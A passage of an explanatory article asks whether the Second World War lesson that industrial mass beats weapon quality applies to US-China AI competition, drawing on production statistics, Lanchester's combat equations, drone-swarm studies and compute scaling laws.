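# Does the Second World War lesson that mass beats quality apply to AI competition?

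## What is the lesson that mass beat quality, and when did it hold?

In the Second World War, the Axis powers (chiefly Germany, Italy and Japan) fought the Allies (chiefly the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain). German and Japanese forces often beat their opponents on equal terms, and Germany had some of the best weapons of the war, but the Allies built far more of nearly everything and won. Many people draw the general lesson that numbers beat quality in a long contest. Commentators now apply this lesson to artificial intelligence (AI), above all to the rivalry between the United States and China, when they discuss whether a country should try to have the best AI or the most.

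Mass means the quantity of resources or units a side can use. In 1943 that meant factories and tanks, and for AI it means chips, electricity, AI systems in operation and users. Quality means how much each unit, such as a tank or an AI system, can do. Mass did beat quality between 1942 and 1945, but by narrower margins than popular accounts suggest, and much of the reason was how industrial war works.

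### The production figures

The usual example is the Battle of Kursk, in western Russia in the summer of 1943. An article from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, gives the familiar account. Germany fielded about 2,700 tanks and assault guns, among them the new Panther, whose gun outranged that of the standard Soviet tank, the T-34. Soviet commanders sent 3,600 tanks into the bulge in the front line where the battle took place, and had 5,000 across the wider front. Within 48 hours more than 150 of the first 200 Panthers were out of action, mostly because of breakdowns and a shortage of repair supplies. Germany lost 1,612 armoured vehicles in the operation and the Soviet Union lost more than 6,000. The article attributes the outcome to industrial production, since the Soviet Union built 24,000 T-34s in 1943 and Germany built only 1,800 Panthers.

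The T-34 figure is too high. Soviet factories built about 15,700 T-34s in 1943. The higher figure is probably the total for Soviet tanks and self-propelled guns (guns mounted on a tank chassis), which the economic historian Harrison (1998) puts at 24,100 in *The economics of World War II*. Comparing T-34s with Panthers also leaves out most German production, because Panthers made up only about a sixth of the 10,700 tanks and self-propelled guns Germany built that year. Soviet factories built between eight and nine T-34s for every Panther, but total Soviet output of tanks and self-propelled guns was only about 2.25 times Germany's.

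The lower ratio makes Kursk a closer battle. By the Hoover article's figures, the Soviet side lost nearly four vehicles for every German one. An army that loses almost four to one while its factories build a little over two to one will usually run out first. The Soviet Union did not, partly because Germany could never send everything east. Harrison assigns two thirds of German ground and air munitions to the eastern front, which gives the Soviet side an advantage there of 3.3 to one in tanks and self-propelled guns from 1942 to 1944. Allied convoys also brought more equipment. The Red Army held the ground after the battle, so it could tow away its damaged tanks and repair them.

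Totals for the whole war make a stronger case than any single battle. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, gives these, with ratios worked out from unrounded figures:

| | Allies | Axis | Allied advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 370,000 | 144,000 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 216,000 | 51,000 | 4.3 to 1 |
| Guns | 1,357,000 | 462,000 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Major naval vessels | 8,999 | 1,734 | 5.2 to 1 |
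| Years served by members of the armed forces | 106.4 million | 76.9 million | 1.4 to 1 |

The Allied lead was much larger in machines than in people. The United States alone built 192,000 combat aircraft between December 1941 and August 1945, more than Germany, Italy and Japan together built in the entire war. Including trainers and transports, the three main Allies built about 640,000 aircraft and the three Axis powers about 207,000, a ratio of roughly three to one.

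Aircraft production is a better guide than tank production to where the war effort went. Harrison (2015), in *World War II*, reviewed a book by the historian Phillips Payson O'Brien and saw much merit in its thesis that air and sea power won the war, rather than the great land battles in the east. According to the lecture slides of Harrison (2019), in *World War II*, aircraft, ships and their equipment made up 74 per cent of American arms production in late 1943, about 65 per cent of British and German production, and 83 per cent of Japanese production in 1944. Of the main powers, only the Soviet Union, at 33 per cent, spent mainly on land warfare.

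The Allies also used air and sea power to destroy Axis weapons before production, during production and on the way to the front, as well as in battle, according to Times Higher Education's review of O'Brien's *How the War Was Won*. Germany built 34,100 combat aircraft in 1944, more than in any earlier year, but still lost control of its own skies. According to the Hoover article, German aviation fuel fell by more than 90 per cent in six months once American bombers struck oil targets in force, and aircraft without fuel added nothing to Germany's mass.

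A larger economy did not always produce a larger mass of troops and weapons. In 1942, with much of its territory occupied, the Soviet Union had about two thirds of Germany's gross domestic product (GDP), yet it built 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns to Germany's 6,200. Both governments put a little over 60 per cent of national output into the war, but Soviet planners did not try to compete in strategic bombers or large fleets, and Soviet plants made long runs of a few standard designs. German firms relied on craftsmen and kept improving the product, which Harrison blames for high costs and small quantities until Germany began to adopt mass production in 1942 and 1943. China, by contrast, had 3.1 times the population and 1.4 times the GDP of Japan and its colonies before the war, but it was too poor to turn that size into armies and equipment, and its economy collapsed under attack.

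### Where the lesson needs qualifying

For the first two or three years of the war, quality was winning. Germany and Japan conquered most of Europe and much of East Asia against richer opponents, through surprise, speed and better-organised forces. Harrison calls the quality of their forces "almost decisive" in that period, and thinks they could have kept beating their enemies throughout the war if numbers had been equal. The Allies' larger economies began to matter only after the quick victories stopped, outside Moscow at the end of 1941 and then at Midway, Alamein and Stalingrad in 1942. The GDP of the Allied great powers was twice that of the Axis in 1941 and 3.1 times by 1944. By then the Allies could replace their losses and survive their mistakes, while Germany had too little in reserve to recover from a defeat on the scale of Stalingrad.

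Courage and leadership also mattered, but *Why the Rich Won* argues that they tended to even out. Defeat usually strengthened an army's resolve, commanders learned, and outright collapses, such as that of the French army in 1940, were rare. With morale roughly equal, supplies decided the outcome. The Red Army of late 1941 often fought to the end while cold, hungry and short of ammunition, which Harrison (2008), in *Industry and the Economy*, describes as "a formula for glorious defeat". This judgement about the importance of supplies is based on the two world wars and need not hold for contests in which one side stays better organised permanently.

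Many Allied weapons were excellent, which is a bigger problem for the popular version of the lesson. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, German crews met Soviet tanks better than their own. The mid-war American P-51 Mustang reached 700 kilometres an hour and had a range of 3,600 kilometres, while the main German fighter, the Messerschmitt 109, reached 630 kilometres an hour and had a range of 820 kilometres. O'Brien points out in *How the War was won* that the Mustang's engine was a British design, and he rates British equipment as often better than German, particularly in air defence and the war at sea.

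Some of the most important Allied advantages came purely from quality. Radar, which finds distant objects from the echo of a radio pulse, is the clearest case. In 1940 British stations used huge fixed aerials and waves more than a metre long. Britain then shared its research on microwave radar with the United States, where a large programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced sets small enough for ships and aircraft. The New Statesman (2021) calls these sets critical in the Battle of the Atlantic in 1943, when the Allies defeated the German submarines. In July 1945, a few weeks before the first atomic bomb fell, staff at *Time* magazine were preparing a cover story on radar as the weapon that had won the war.

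Codebreaking gave the Allies another such advantage. British codebreakers read much of the German military's radio traffic, and American ones worked out that a Japanese fleet was heading for Midway in June 1942. The US Navy met four Japanese aircraft carriers there with three of its own, sank all four and lost one. American shipyards had not yet delivered the large number of new carriers that came later in the war, so superior production cannot explain the result. The proximity fuze, a tiny radio device, set off a shell when it passed close to an aircraft, so gunners no longer had to guess the right moment in advance. It was a major improvement in quality, and American factories then made some 22 million of them.

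The Allies had more weapons and, in several fields, better ones, so their victory alone cannot show how much numbers contributed. The best evidence that mass mattered is that they also won where their individual weapons or soldiers were inferior, as the T-34 was to the Panther in 1943, and that they needed a large surplus to do it. In the west and the Pacific, British and American forces built up roughly a three-to-one advantage in most equipment before the Axis gave way.

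### The atomic bomb

The largest jump in quality came at the end of the war. In March 1945 about 300 American bombers burned out a large part of Tokyo in one night, and in August one aircraft destroyed Hiroshima with one bomb. Building that bomb took industrial mass as well as a few brilliant physicists. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it, was one of the largest industrial undertakings of the war. It cost about $2 billion in the money of the time and employed close to 130,000 people at its peak in 1944.

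More than four fifths of that money went to industrial plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, and about four per cent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapon. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the kind that a bomb needs, and nobody knew which method of separating it would work at scale. The project therefore built several enormous plants at Oak Ridge to try different methods at the same time, and reactors at Hanford to make plutonium as an alternative. The United States could take this gamble with under one per cent of its total war spending. Germany also had gifted nuclear physicists, but it never moved beyond laboratory-scale research.

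Mass made quality possible in the case of the atomic bomb, because the United States had enough resources to spare for a project that might have produced nothing. Harrison stresses that success was uncertain, and that until the bomb existed the Allies had no alternative to outproducing the enemy. Germany made a comparable bet on the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. It launched about 3,000 of them, but according to the Hoover Institution article they had no effect on the outcome of the war. The V-2 was far more advanced than any Allied missile, but it was inaccurate and expensive, and it carried an ordinary explosive charge.

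During the Second World War, the side with less mass never made a technological leap as large as the atomic bomb, so the war doesn't show whether the side with more mass would still have won against such a leap.

### Five conditions under which mass won

Five features of the war explain why numbers could overcome better weapons. The lesson applies to AI to the extent that AI competition shares them.

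1. Every unit had to be built separately. A firm could copy the drawings of a good tank for almost nothing, but each tank still took its own steel, machine time and labour. Better weapons therefore usually meant fewer weapons. Without its gun and radio, a heavy Tiger tank cost Germany about 251,000 Reichsmarks and an older Panzer IV about 103,000, so each Tiger used up the price of more than two ordinary tanks. Long production runs widened the gap, because workers and managers grew faster with practice. Output per worker in American munitions plants doubled between 1942 and 1944.

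2. Losses were continuous. Attrition, the wearing down of forces through losses on both sides, kept emptying the stock of weapons, and factories had to keep refilling it. Germany had 2,304 Panthers at the front on 1 September 1944, the highest number it ever reached, and reported 692 lost in that month alone. Its factories were making around 315 a month that year. A small force of superb tanks might have held its value for years if nobody had been shooting at it. Under attrition, the rate of replacement mattered more than the quality of what stood in the depot on the first day.

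3. The war lasted long enough for production to tell. France fell in six weeks in 1940, and the size of its economy did it no good. Industrial strength takes time to become military strength, even for a country that has prepared. American planners between the wars expected mobilisation to take 18 months, but many items needed two to three years to reach full production, as Hacker (2025), in *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back on its Feet*, records. One rifle manufacturer reckoned that contacts with the army before the war had saved it a whole year. The United States also chose a strategy that put off its hardest campaigns until its factories had caught up. It could afford to wait, because its enemies could barely reach it.

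4. The quality gap was modest. A Panther had armour up to 100 millimetres thick and a T-34 about half that, but the T-34 was faster and could travel 300 kilometres where the Panther managed 177. Several T-34s could destroy a Panther, and a single one could do so from the side. In the air, the best German, British, Soviet and American fighters of the middle of the war differed in top speed by little more than a tenth. Even the Messerschmitt 262, a German jet far faster than any Allied fighter, arrived late and in small numbers. More units can make up for weaker units only if the weaker unit can do some harm to the stronger, and no number of tanks or ordinary fighters was a substitute for an atomic bomb.

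5. The better weapon did not help its owner invent the next one faster. After the shock of 1941 a German commission examined the T-34, and the Panther took over its sloped armour and wide tracks. By 1943 the new German tanks were ahead, and in 1944 Soviet factories answered with a T-34 that carried a much larger gun. Harrison describes the improvement of weapons as a global process in which all the military powers took part, each trying to stay a step ahead. A lead gave an army better odds in the field for a year or two while its enemy studied the captured examples. It did nothing for the engineers at the drawing board, who designed the next tank with the same pencils and at the same speed as before.

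Some of these conditions are better supported than others. Harrison's figures and account of the war directly support the conditions on losses and time. The conditions on copying and invention are harder to establish from the historical record because they held for every weapon of the period, none of which could copy itself or design its successor.

The conditions also depended on each other. Attrition matters little in a short war, and a long war favours the bigger producer only if neither side makes a breakthrough in the meantime. Failing just one of the five conditions could therefore be enough to stop the lesson applying to an AI contest. For instance, if one side's lead let it improve faster and faster, its rival's larger stock of chips might never matter.

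### AI terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules a programmer has written. The models at the centre of the present rivalry take in text, images or computer code and produce the same kinds of material, including answers, essays, working software and plans. Many can also use other programs to carry out jobs that take hours.

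To train a model, developers start with weights that are close to random and give the model a huge quantity of text or other data with parts held back. The model predicts the missing part, and a program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights encode a great deal about language, facts and reasoning. Developers then train the model further on tasks they can score, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing faulty code. A large training run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

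Running a finished model to do work is called inference. Every question a user asks and every program a model writes takes processing, so a company with many users needs many chips even if it never trains another model. The model's weights are a file, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run one copy or a hundred thousand.

Compute is the processing power that both activities use. It comes from chips in data centres, which are warehouses of computers with large supplies of electricity and cooling. Researchers often measure it by the number of basic arithmetic operations that a training run needs, or that a chip can perform each second. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time. A quality lead is the gap between the two sides' best models, measured in test scores or in the months the follower takes to match the leader's current best model.

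Training an AI model is most like designing a weapon, since the developer pays for it once regardless of how many copies it later runs. Inference is more like keeping weapons in the field, where each additional unit uses more fuel and supplies. Most of the war economy went to the step in between, manufacturing the weapons. For an AI model, that step only requires copying a file, although the chips still have to be manufactured.

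### What counts as mass and as quality in AI

Writers who compare AI competition to the war do not always mean the same thing by mass. Some mean chips, others power stations, engineers or customers, and a country can be ahead in one and behind in another. The table below lists the main candidates, with the nearest wartime counterpart to each in the last column. Some of these matches are loose.

| Resource | Mass | Quality | Wartime counterpart |
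|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number of AI chips in working data centres | Calculations per second from each chip | Factories and machine tools |
| Electricity | Power available to data centres | Calculations per unit of energy | Coal and oil |
| Models at work | Copies running at the same time | Capability of each copy | Tanks in the field, and the combat value of each |
| People | Trained researchers and engineers | Ability of the strongest few | Weapons designers and production engineers |
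| Use | People, firms and public bodies that use AI | Useful work that each gets out of it | Equipped units, and the skill of their crews |
| Automated AI research | AI systems working on better AI | How good each one's ideas and experiments are | None |

A developer can use the same chips for training, which raises a model's quality, or for inference, which runs more copies of it. German industry faced a similar choice between Tigers and Panzer IVs, but converting a tank plant took months, whereas a data centre can often switch quickly. A side with more chips may therefore end up with both the better model and more copies, much as surplus industrial capacity let the United States build the atomic bomb.

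Improvements in quality can also increase quantity. If engineers find a method that gives the same ability for half the computation, the chips they already own can run twice as many copies of an AI model. In 1943, improving the design of the tanks already at the front could not have doubled their number.

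## How many weaker units beat fewer better ones, and does AI change the answer?

The Allies needed a large surplus of weapons to beat the Axis. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester had published equations for calculating how large such a surplus must be. Military analysts still use them, and American and Chinese writers now apply them to AI-controlled drones. The equations' best-known result is that a modest advantage in numbers can make up for a large gap in quality. However, this result depends on how the two sides fight, and the records of real battles give it little support.

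### Lanchester's square law

Imagine a red force of R units fighting a green force of G units. Each red unit destroys r green units an hour, and each green unit destroys g red units an hour, so r and g measure the quality of a unit. If every unit can see the enemy and shoot, the losses on each side depend on how many enemies are shooting:

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

The first equation means that red loses units at a rate equal to the number of green units multiplied by the number each can destroy in an hour. The second gives green's losses in the same way. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other, which removes time and leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides, which adds up the losses over the whole battle, then gives:

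rR² − gG² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive to the end. Red therefore cannot run out of units first, because the quantity would be negative if R were zero. Each side's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, and the stronger side wins. Numbers are squared because extra units add firepower and also give the enemy more targets to destroy.

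Red and green forces are evenly matched when rR² equals gG², where R and G are their numbers and r and g are the effectiveness of each unit. If a green unit is q times as effective as a red one, red needs √q times as many units to match green. Units four times as effective can therefore match an enemy that outnumbers them by only two to one, and units nine times as effective can match one that outnumbers them by three to one. By this rule, 401 drones beat 200 that are four times as good, because 401² is 160,801 and 4 × 200² is 160,000. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) states the same result for the smaller army, which must be more than four times as effective to beat an enemy with twice its numbers.

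MacKay gives an example chosen to resemble the Battle of Kursk. Red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective as a red one. Red wins and keeps half its force. But if green can fight the two halves of the red force one after the other, green wins both fights and keeps 58 per cent of its own units. Under the square law, mass is therefore an advantage only when all of it can fight at once.

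### When numbers count for less

Lanchester also described fighting in which a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, rather than by their square. In a line of swordsmen, those at the back cannot reach the enemy until a place opens. Artillery firing blindly into a wood gives a similar result because a larger force in the wood presents more targets for stray shells. Under this linear law, a unit nine times as effective makes up for odds of nine to one.

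Which law applies can depend on whether the enemy can find its targets. MacKay points out that tanks dispersed and hidden at the edge of a wood can aim at the enemy, while the enemy has to fire blindly. A large force that cannot see its targets loses much of the benefit of its size.

Missiles need a different model because they arrive in bursts and the defender can shoot them down. Captain Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School developed one for battles between warships. It subtracts the missiles the defenders can stop from the missiles that arrive, then divides the remainder by the number of hits needed to put a ship out of action. Suppose four ships can each stop three missiles and each sink after two hits. A salvo of 12 missiles does no damage, but a salvo of 18 gets six through and sinks three ships.

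Missiles do damage only when there are more of them than the defence can stop. Striking first also matters a great deal, because a sunk ship can't fire back. Davis (2025), a US Army colonel, argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that attack drones behave like missile salvos. Davis recommends that forces within reach of enemy drones spread out, gather quickly to take an objective, and then spread out again, because massing troops in the old way lets the enemy find and destroy them.

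### The RAND study

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and six co-authors at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examine how AI would affect these calculations. The four competitions are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They recommend that the US military look for uses of AI that draw on mass, deception, resilience to cyber attack and mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them.

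According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the RAND team estimates that the Messerschmitt 262 jet had about a nine-to-one advantage in lethality over the P-51D Mustang. By the square law, three Mustangs for every jet would have been enough to cancel that advantage. With equal numbers, the Americans would lose about nine Mustangs for each jet they shot down. With three times as many Mustangs shooting, they would lose only three per jet, which matches the ratio of Mustangs to jets, so neither side would gain an advantage.

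The modern version sets 300 very capable autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper drones, again with a nine-to-one difference in quality. The drones win, since 950² is 902,500 and 9 × 300² is 810,000, and about 300 of them would survive. Under the same equations, the fighters would beat 850 drones, so having about a tenth fewer drones reverses the result.

RAND suggests that nine to one is probably about the largest quality advantage any side can get over a sophisticated opponent. If that is right, three times the numbers will always be enough to offset it under the square law. *Geek of the week*, on the Australian defence commentary site The Strategist, describes an earlier RAND analysis of air combat with China in which Chinese numbers overcame an American quality advantage of 27 to one. Offsetting that advantage takes about 5.2 times the numbers, the square root of 27, so numbers could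 still win. But the ceiling of nine is a judgement about future aircraft, and one historical jet cannot establish it.

When forces can hide, their enemies have to fire blind, and numbers lose the extra weight that the square law gives them under aimed fire. The RAND team expects AI to help forces hide by running large numbers of decoys, faking radio traffic and timing movements for gaps in satellite coverage. It argues that even a very capable AI could not reliably find forces hidden this way, partly because combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and ordinary battlefields may be easier.

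### What mass costs

Comparing 950 drones with 300 fighters leaves out the price of each force. If an advanced aircraft costs c times as much as a simple one and both sides spend the same amount, one side has c simple aircraft for every advanced one on the other. Under the square law, each advanced aircraft must then be more than c² times as effective as a simple one for its side to win. At twice the price, it must be more than four times as effective, and at five times the price, more than 25 times.

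The Messerschmitt 262 probably passed this test. If it cost one and a half times as much as a Mustang, it had to be only 2.25 times as effective, and by RAND's estimate it was nine times as effective, so the jets would have won at equal spending. To get three Mustangs for each jet, the United States would have had to spend twice as much as Germany, which it could afford to do. The example therefore shows a richer side outspending a poorer one, rather than cheap aircraft being the better buy.

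AI could reverse this by making simple aircraft much cheaper. An aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support. It also needs no flying hours to keep a pilot in practice, so an air force can store it for years and test it occasionally, as it does with missiles. The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would. By the cost rule, the J-20 would have to be more than 22 times as effective to be worth its price. If it were nine times as effective, three robotic aircraft could match it for 64 per cent of its price.

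This conclusion depends on the drone's price. If better sensors and a longer range doubled the robotic fighter's cost, the price ratio would fall to 2.35 and the threshold to about 5.5. A crewed fighter nine times as effective would then be the better buy. The argument therefore holds only if the Pentagon follows the RAND team's advice to resist loading its drones with expensive features.

Some of the evidence for cheap drones does not depend on Lanchester's square law, because it compares drones with missiles, which do not fight each other. Davis calculates that one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, costs as much as 130 first-person-view drones, small aircraft that an operator steers into the target using video from the drone's camera. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds, that makes 13 hits for the price of one missile.

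The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls the combination of low price and accuracy "precise mass". During the Second World War, bomber forces dropped thousands of bombs because most missed. Cheap chips and cameras have since made small weapons accurate, which reduces the trade-off between quantity and quality.

### How well the laws fit real battles

The basic equations wrongly predict that Germany would destroy the Soviet force at Kursk. By the Hoover Institution's count, the Soviet side had about a third more armoured vehicles in the bulge and lost nearly four for every one Germany lost. Under the equations, those losses imply that a German vehicle was about five times as effective as a Soviet one, when it needed to be only 1.8 times as effective for Germany to win. The prediction fails because the equations leave out reinforcements, repairs and retreats.

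Researchers have tested Lanchester's laws against daily records of Kursk and the Ardennes campaign, the German offensive in Belgium and Luxembourg in the winter of 1944 to 1945. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that none of the basic laws fitted well or did consistently better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) rejected both the linear and the square law for that campaign. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests in a row that used data the institute had compiled and failed to establish the square law.

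*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports an earlier analysis of Kursk in which the linear law explained 62 per cent of the variation in losses and the square law 29 per cent. In the paper's own analysis, Soviet losses were worst compared with Germany's on the days when the Soviet numerical advantage was greatest, which is the opposite of what the square law predicts.

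The tonnage of small-arms ammunition that German troops used each day, multiplied by the number of Soviet troops present, had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. But from the fourth day on, the tonnage was unrelated to the number of German troops. Gunfire caused losses, as one would expect, but the number of soldiers in the battle was not a reliable guide to how many were shooting.

MacKay does not find the poor fit surprising, because the square law describes constant fighting in which everyone takes part, and nobody keeps careful daily records in such conditions. Battles with good records tend to be strings of smaller engagements. This is a fair defence of the law as a description of a single close fight, but it also means the law cannot predict a campaign's result from the two sides' total numbers.

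Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the British journal *Air Power Review*, found that air combat does not obey the square law either, even though Lanchester had aircraft in mind. They also found that attackers and defenders follow different patterns. Their data came from the Battle of Britain, other air campaigns of the Second World War, the Pacific war and Korea, according to *How far can mathematical models of war and combat be trusted?*, a summary prepared for the Research Excellence Framework, the British assessment of university research.

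MacKay shows that a few greatly superior units surrounded by targets may fight under something close to the linear law, at least at first, because the larger force cannot use all its weapons at once. If the Messerschmitt 262 fought this way, the Americans would have needed nine Mustangs for each jet instead of three. In the spring of 1945 they were sending up hundreds of fighters at a time against a few dozen jets at most, which was enough under either law. They also caught many jets taking off and landing, when speed did not protect them. The American victory therefore does not show that three to one would have been enough.

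Drones have no morale and do not retreat unless programmed to, so a battle between two swarms may come closer to Lanchester's assumptions. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacking swarm flying at a valuable target while a defending swarm tried to stop it. Doubling the number of attackers doubled the number of defenders needed. Doubling the attackers' rate of fire raised the number of defenders needed by only about half, because that number grew as roughly the 0.6 power of the rate of fire. The square law would give a power of 0.5, so numbers mattered almost as much, relative to rate of fire, as Lanchester predicted.

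Quality still mattered when it came to weapon range. When the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attacking swarm was in effect 10 to 100 times as large, and extra defenders could hardly make up for it. This resembles the wartime condition that the weaker unit must be able to do some harm to the stronger.

The results of such simulations depend on details of the programming. Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, found that some models let defenders keep repelling attackers after the defenders had almost certainly been destroyed. They call this "ghost herding", and it makes a defence look much stronger than it is, so planners using such a model would buy too few drones.

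The table shows how much the answer depends on the weight given to numbers. Each row multiplies effectiveness by the number of units raised to a different power. The last row uses values that MacKay reports from Hartley's analysis of a range of battles.

| Basis | Power of numbers | Numbers needed to offset a ninefold quality advantage | Quality advantage needed to justify 4.7 times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
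| Square law | 2 | 3 to 1 | 22 |
| Simulated drones, from Clark and colleagues | About 1.7 | 3.7 to 1 | 13 |
| Linear law | 1 | 9 to 1 | 4.7 |
| Past battles, from Hartley | 0.7 | 23 to 1 | 3 |

If the crewed fighter is nine times as effective, the robotic aircraft are the better buy in the first two rows and the worse buy in the last two, with the switch at a power of about 1.4. The case for replacing advanced fighters with cheap robotic ones therefore depends on an assumption that simulations support but the historical records do not.

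Chance also makes narrow margins unreliable, so one extra drone in 401 would not decide a real battle. Liang and Zhong (2025), of China's National University of Defense Technology, added random variation to the square law in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* to study the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. They found that the rule's validity depended mainly on how effective each side was and how many losses it would accept.

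### How AI changes the fighting

Besides lowering the price of a unit, AI could increase the share of a force that can fight at the same time. Most drones in Ukraine still need a human operator, as well as people to load, repair and reprogram them. Davis notes that more drones currently mean more people. An army with a million drones and 10,000 operators can fly about 10,000 at once, and the rest can only serve as replacements. If software did the flying, many more could attack together, and the battle would follow the square law more closely.

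Chinese military writers have made this argument explicitly. *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published an article on 17 March 2026 about winning by quantity with drone swarms. McCauley (2026) summarises it for the US Army War College in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*. The writers cite Lanchester's square law and argue that connected, intelligent drones could finally make full use of superior numbers. Small, cheap machines could then replace some expensive, high-performance weapons.

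The Chinese authors attach conditions: a country must control costs, produce drones in very large quantities and keep the units that use them supplied. They also insist that people remain essential for judging strategy, setting objectives and reacting to surprises. McCauley thinks this reliance on human control could reduce the effect of autonomous weapons. The Chinese article does not commit the PLA to anything, but it could influence what China buys.

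According to Davis, hitting drones with bullets, missiles or other drones is still the main way to stop them, and jamming has had mixed results. But jamming is a particular threat to large swarms, because a transmitter that blocks a frequency cuts the radio link between operators and all the drones using it, however many there are. Both sides in Ukraine have found ways round new jamming methods, often in less than 12 weeks, by changing frequencies or by steering drones through long fibre-optic cables. AI offers another way. NDU Press (2026), the US National Defense University's publisher, describes Ukrainian drones whose operators select a target from outside the jammed area, after which an image-recognition program keeps the drone on course without a radio link.

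Software can improve a whole force at once. A developer can send better targeting software to every compatible drone for very little money, whereas the Soviet Union had to build new T-34s to put a larger gun in the field. Under the square law, an update that doubles the effectiveness of 950 drones is worth about 390 extra drones. In one simulation by Clark and colleagues, two swarms of 40 drones each had identical weapons. The attackers won because they were programmed to fly around the defenders, who had no such instruction.

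Software updates favour the side that learns faster from combat and can get the new version to its units. They do not favour mass as such, because advanced fighters also run on software and gain just as much from updates. A side with fewer drones could overtake a larger rival in a few weeks if its programmers found a tactic that the rival could not quickly copy.

The same uniformity creates a risk for large forces. Suppose a country sends 1,100 drones against 300 fighters that are nine times as effective, so that it needs just over 900 to win. If each drone independently has a one-in-ten chance of breaking down, about 990 will work and the swarm should still win. If instead there is a one-in-ten chance that all the drones share a fatal flaw, the whole swarm will fail one time in ten, no matter how many copies the country builds.

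Even before software, weapons of the same design shared faults, as Panther tanks did at Kursk, but Soviet troops could not make Panthers break down on command. An enemy who finds a flaw in drone software can keep it secret and use it against every drone that runs it when the enemy chooses. The RAND team warns that AI systems become targets for cyber attack, although it also expects AI to help defenders by writing programs with fewer flaws. A country can protect itself by using several independent designs, but this shortens production runs and raises prices.

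### Who can build drones in quantity

A country no longer needs the largest economy to achieve mass. Ukraine's economy ranks 57th in the world, but Davis estimates that the country can make about four million drones a year. The Pentagon plans to field more than 300,000, which is less than Ukraine could make in a month at that rate, although Ukraine's drones are mostly small and short-lived. One Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 drones a month, while the United States makes 50,000 standard 155-millimetre artillery shells.

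Poorer forces can also make a rich opponent spend heavily. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have attacked ships in the Red Sea with drones that cost between $2,000 and $20,000. Davis compares these with an American SM-3 interceptor missile, which costs more than $15 million, at least 750 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because the US Navy designed the SM-3 to stop ballistic missiles and has cheaper weapons against drones. Even those usually cost far more than their targets, so Ukraine has turned to cheap drones that ram other drones.

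China is best placed to produce on a larger scale. The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's small civilian drones, and manufacturers elsewhere, including many in Ukraine, depend on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. The American defence analyst Scharre (2026) argues that the United States will not have the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. In this part of the rivalry, the United States is closer to Germany's position in 1943, with excellent weapons in small numbers.

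Distance limits what China could do with small, cheap drones. These now regularly reach beyond 30 kilometres, which is enough for the front line in Ukraine, but the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and American bases in Japan and Guam are much further from the Chinese coast. Drones that cross such distances need more fuel, larger engines and better navigation, or ships and aircraft to carry them part of the way. This raises the price of each drone that reaches the battle, so the same budget delivers fewer of them, and under the square law the force's strength falls with the square of their number.

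## Are chips, data centres and electricity the industrial mass of AI?

In 1943 a country with more factories, steel and oil could usually put more weapons in the field. For AI the nearest equivalent is compute, which takes chips, data centres and electricity. These are expensive and slow to build, as factories were. But more compute gives a developer better AI systems as well as more of them, whereas more steel mostly gave an army more tanks.

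*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, argues that computing power is comparable to oil and steel. It is scarce, a few suppliers control it, governments can restrict who gets it, and both economies and armies benefit from it, according to the essay. When the essay appeared, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was spending nearly ten times as much on computing power as on salaries. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost three times as much, after inflation, as its leading chip had five years earlier.

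### What extra compute buys

Developers turn compute into capability by training models, running experiments to find better training methods, and running the finished models (inference). The capability gained from extra compute differs greatly among these three uses.

A model's loss measures how wrong its predictions are during training. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, a relationship known as a scaling law. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), from a British research organisation, works through the numbers. If L is the loss, C is the training compute and k is a constant, then:

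L = k / C^0.05

Doubling the compute divides the loss by 2^0.05, or about 1.035, so the loss falls by a little over three per cent. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute.

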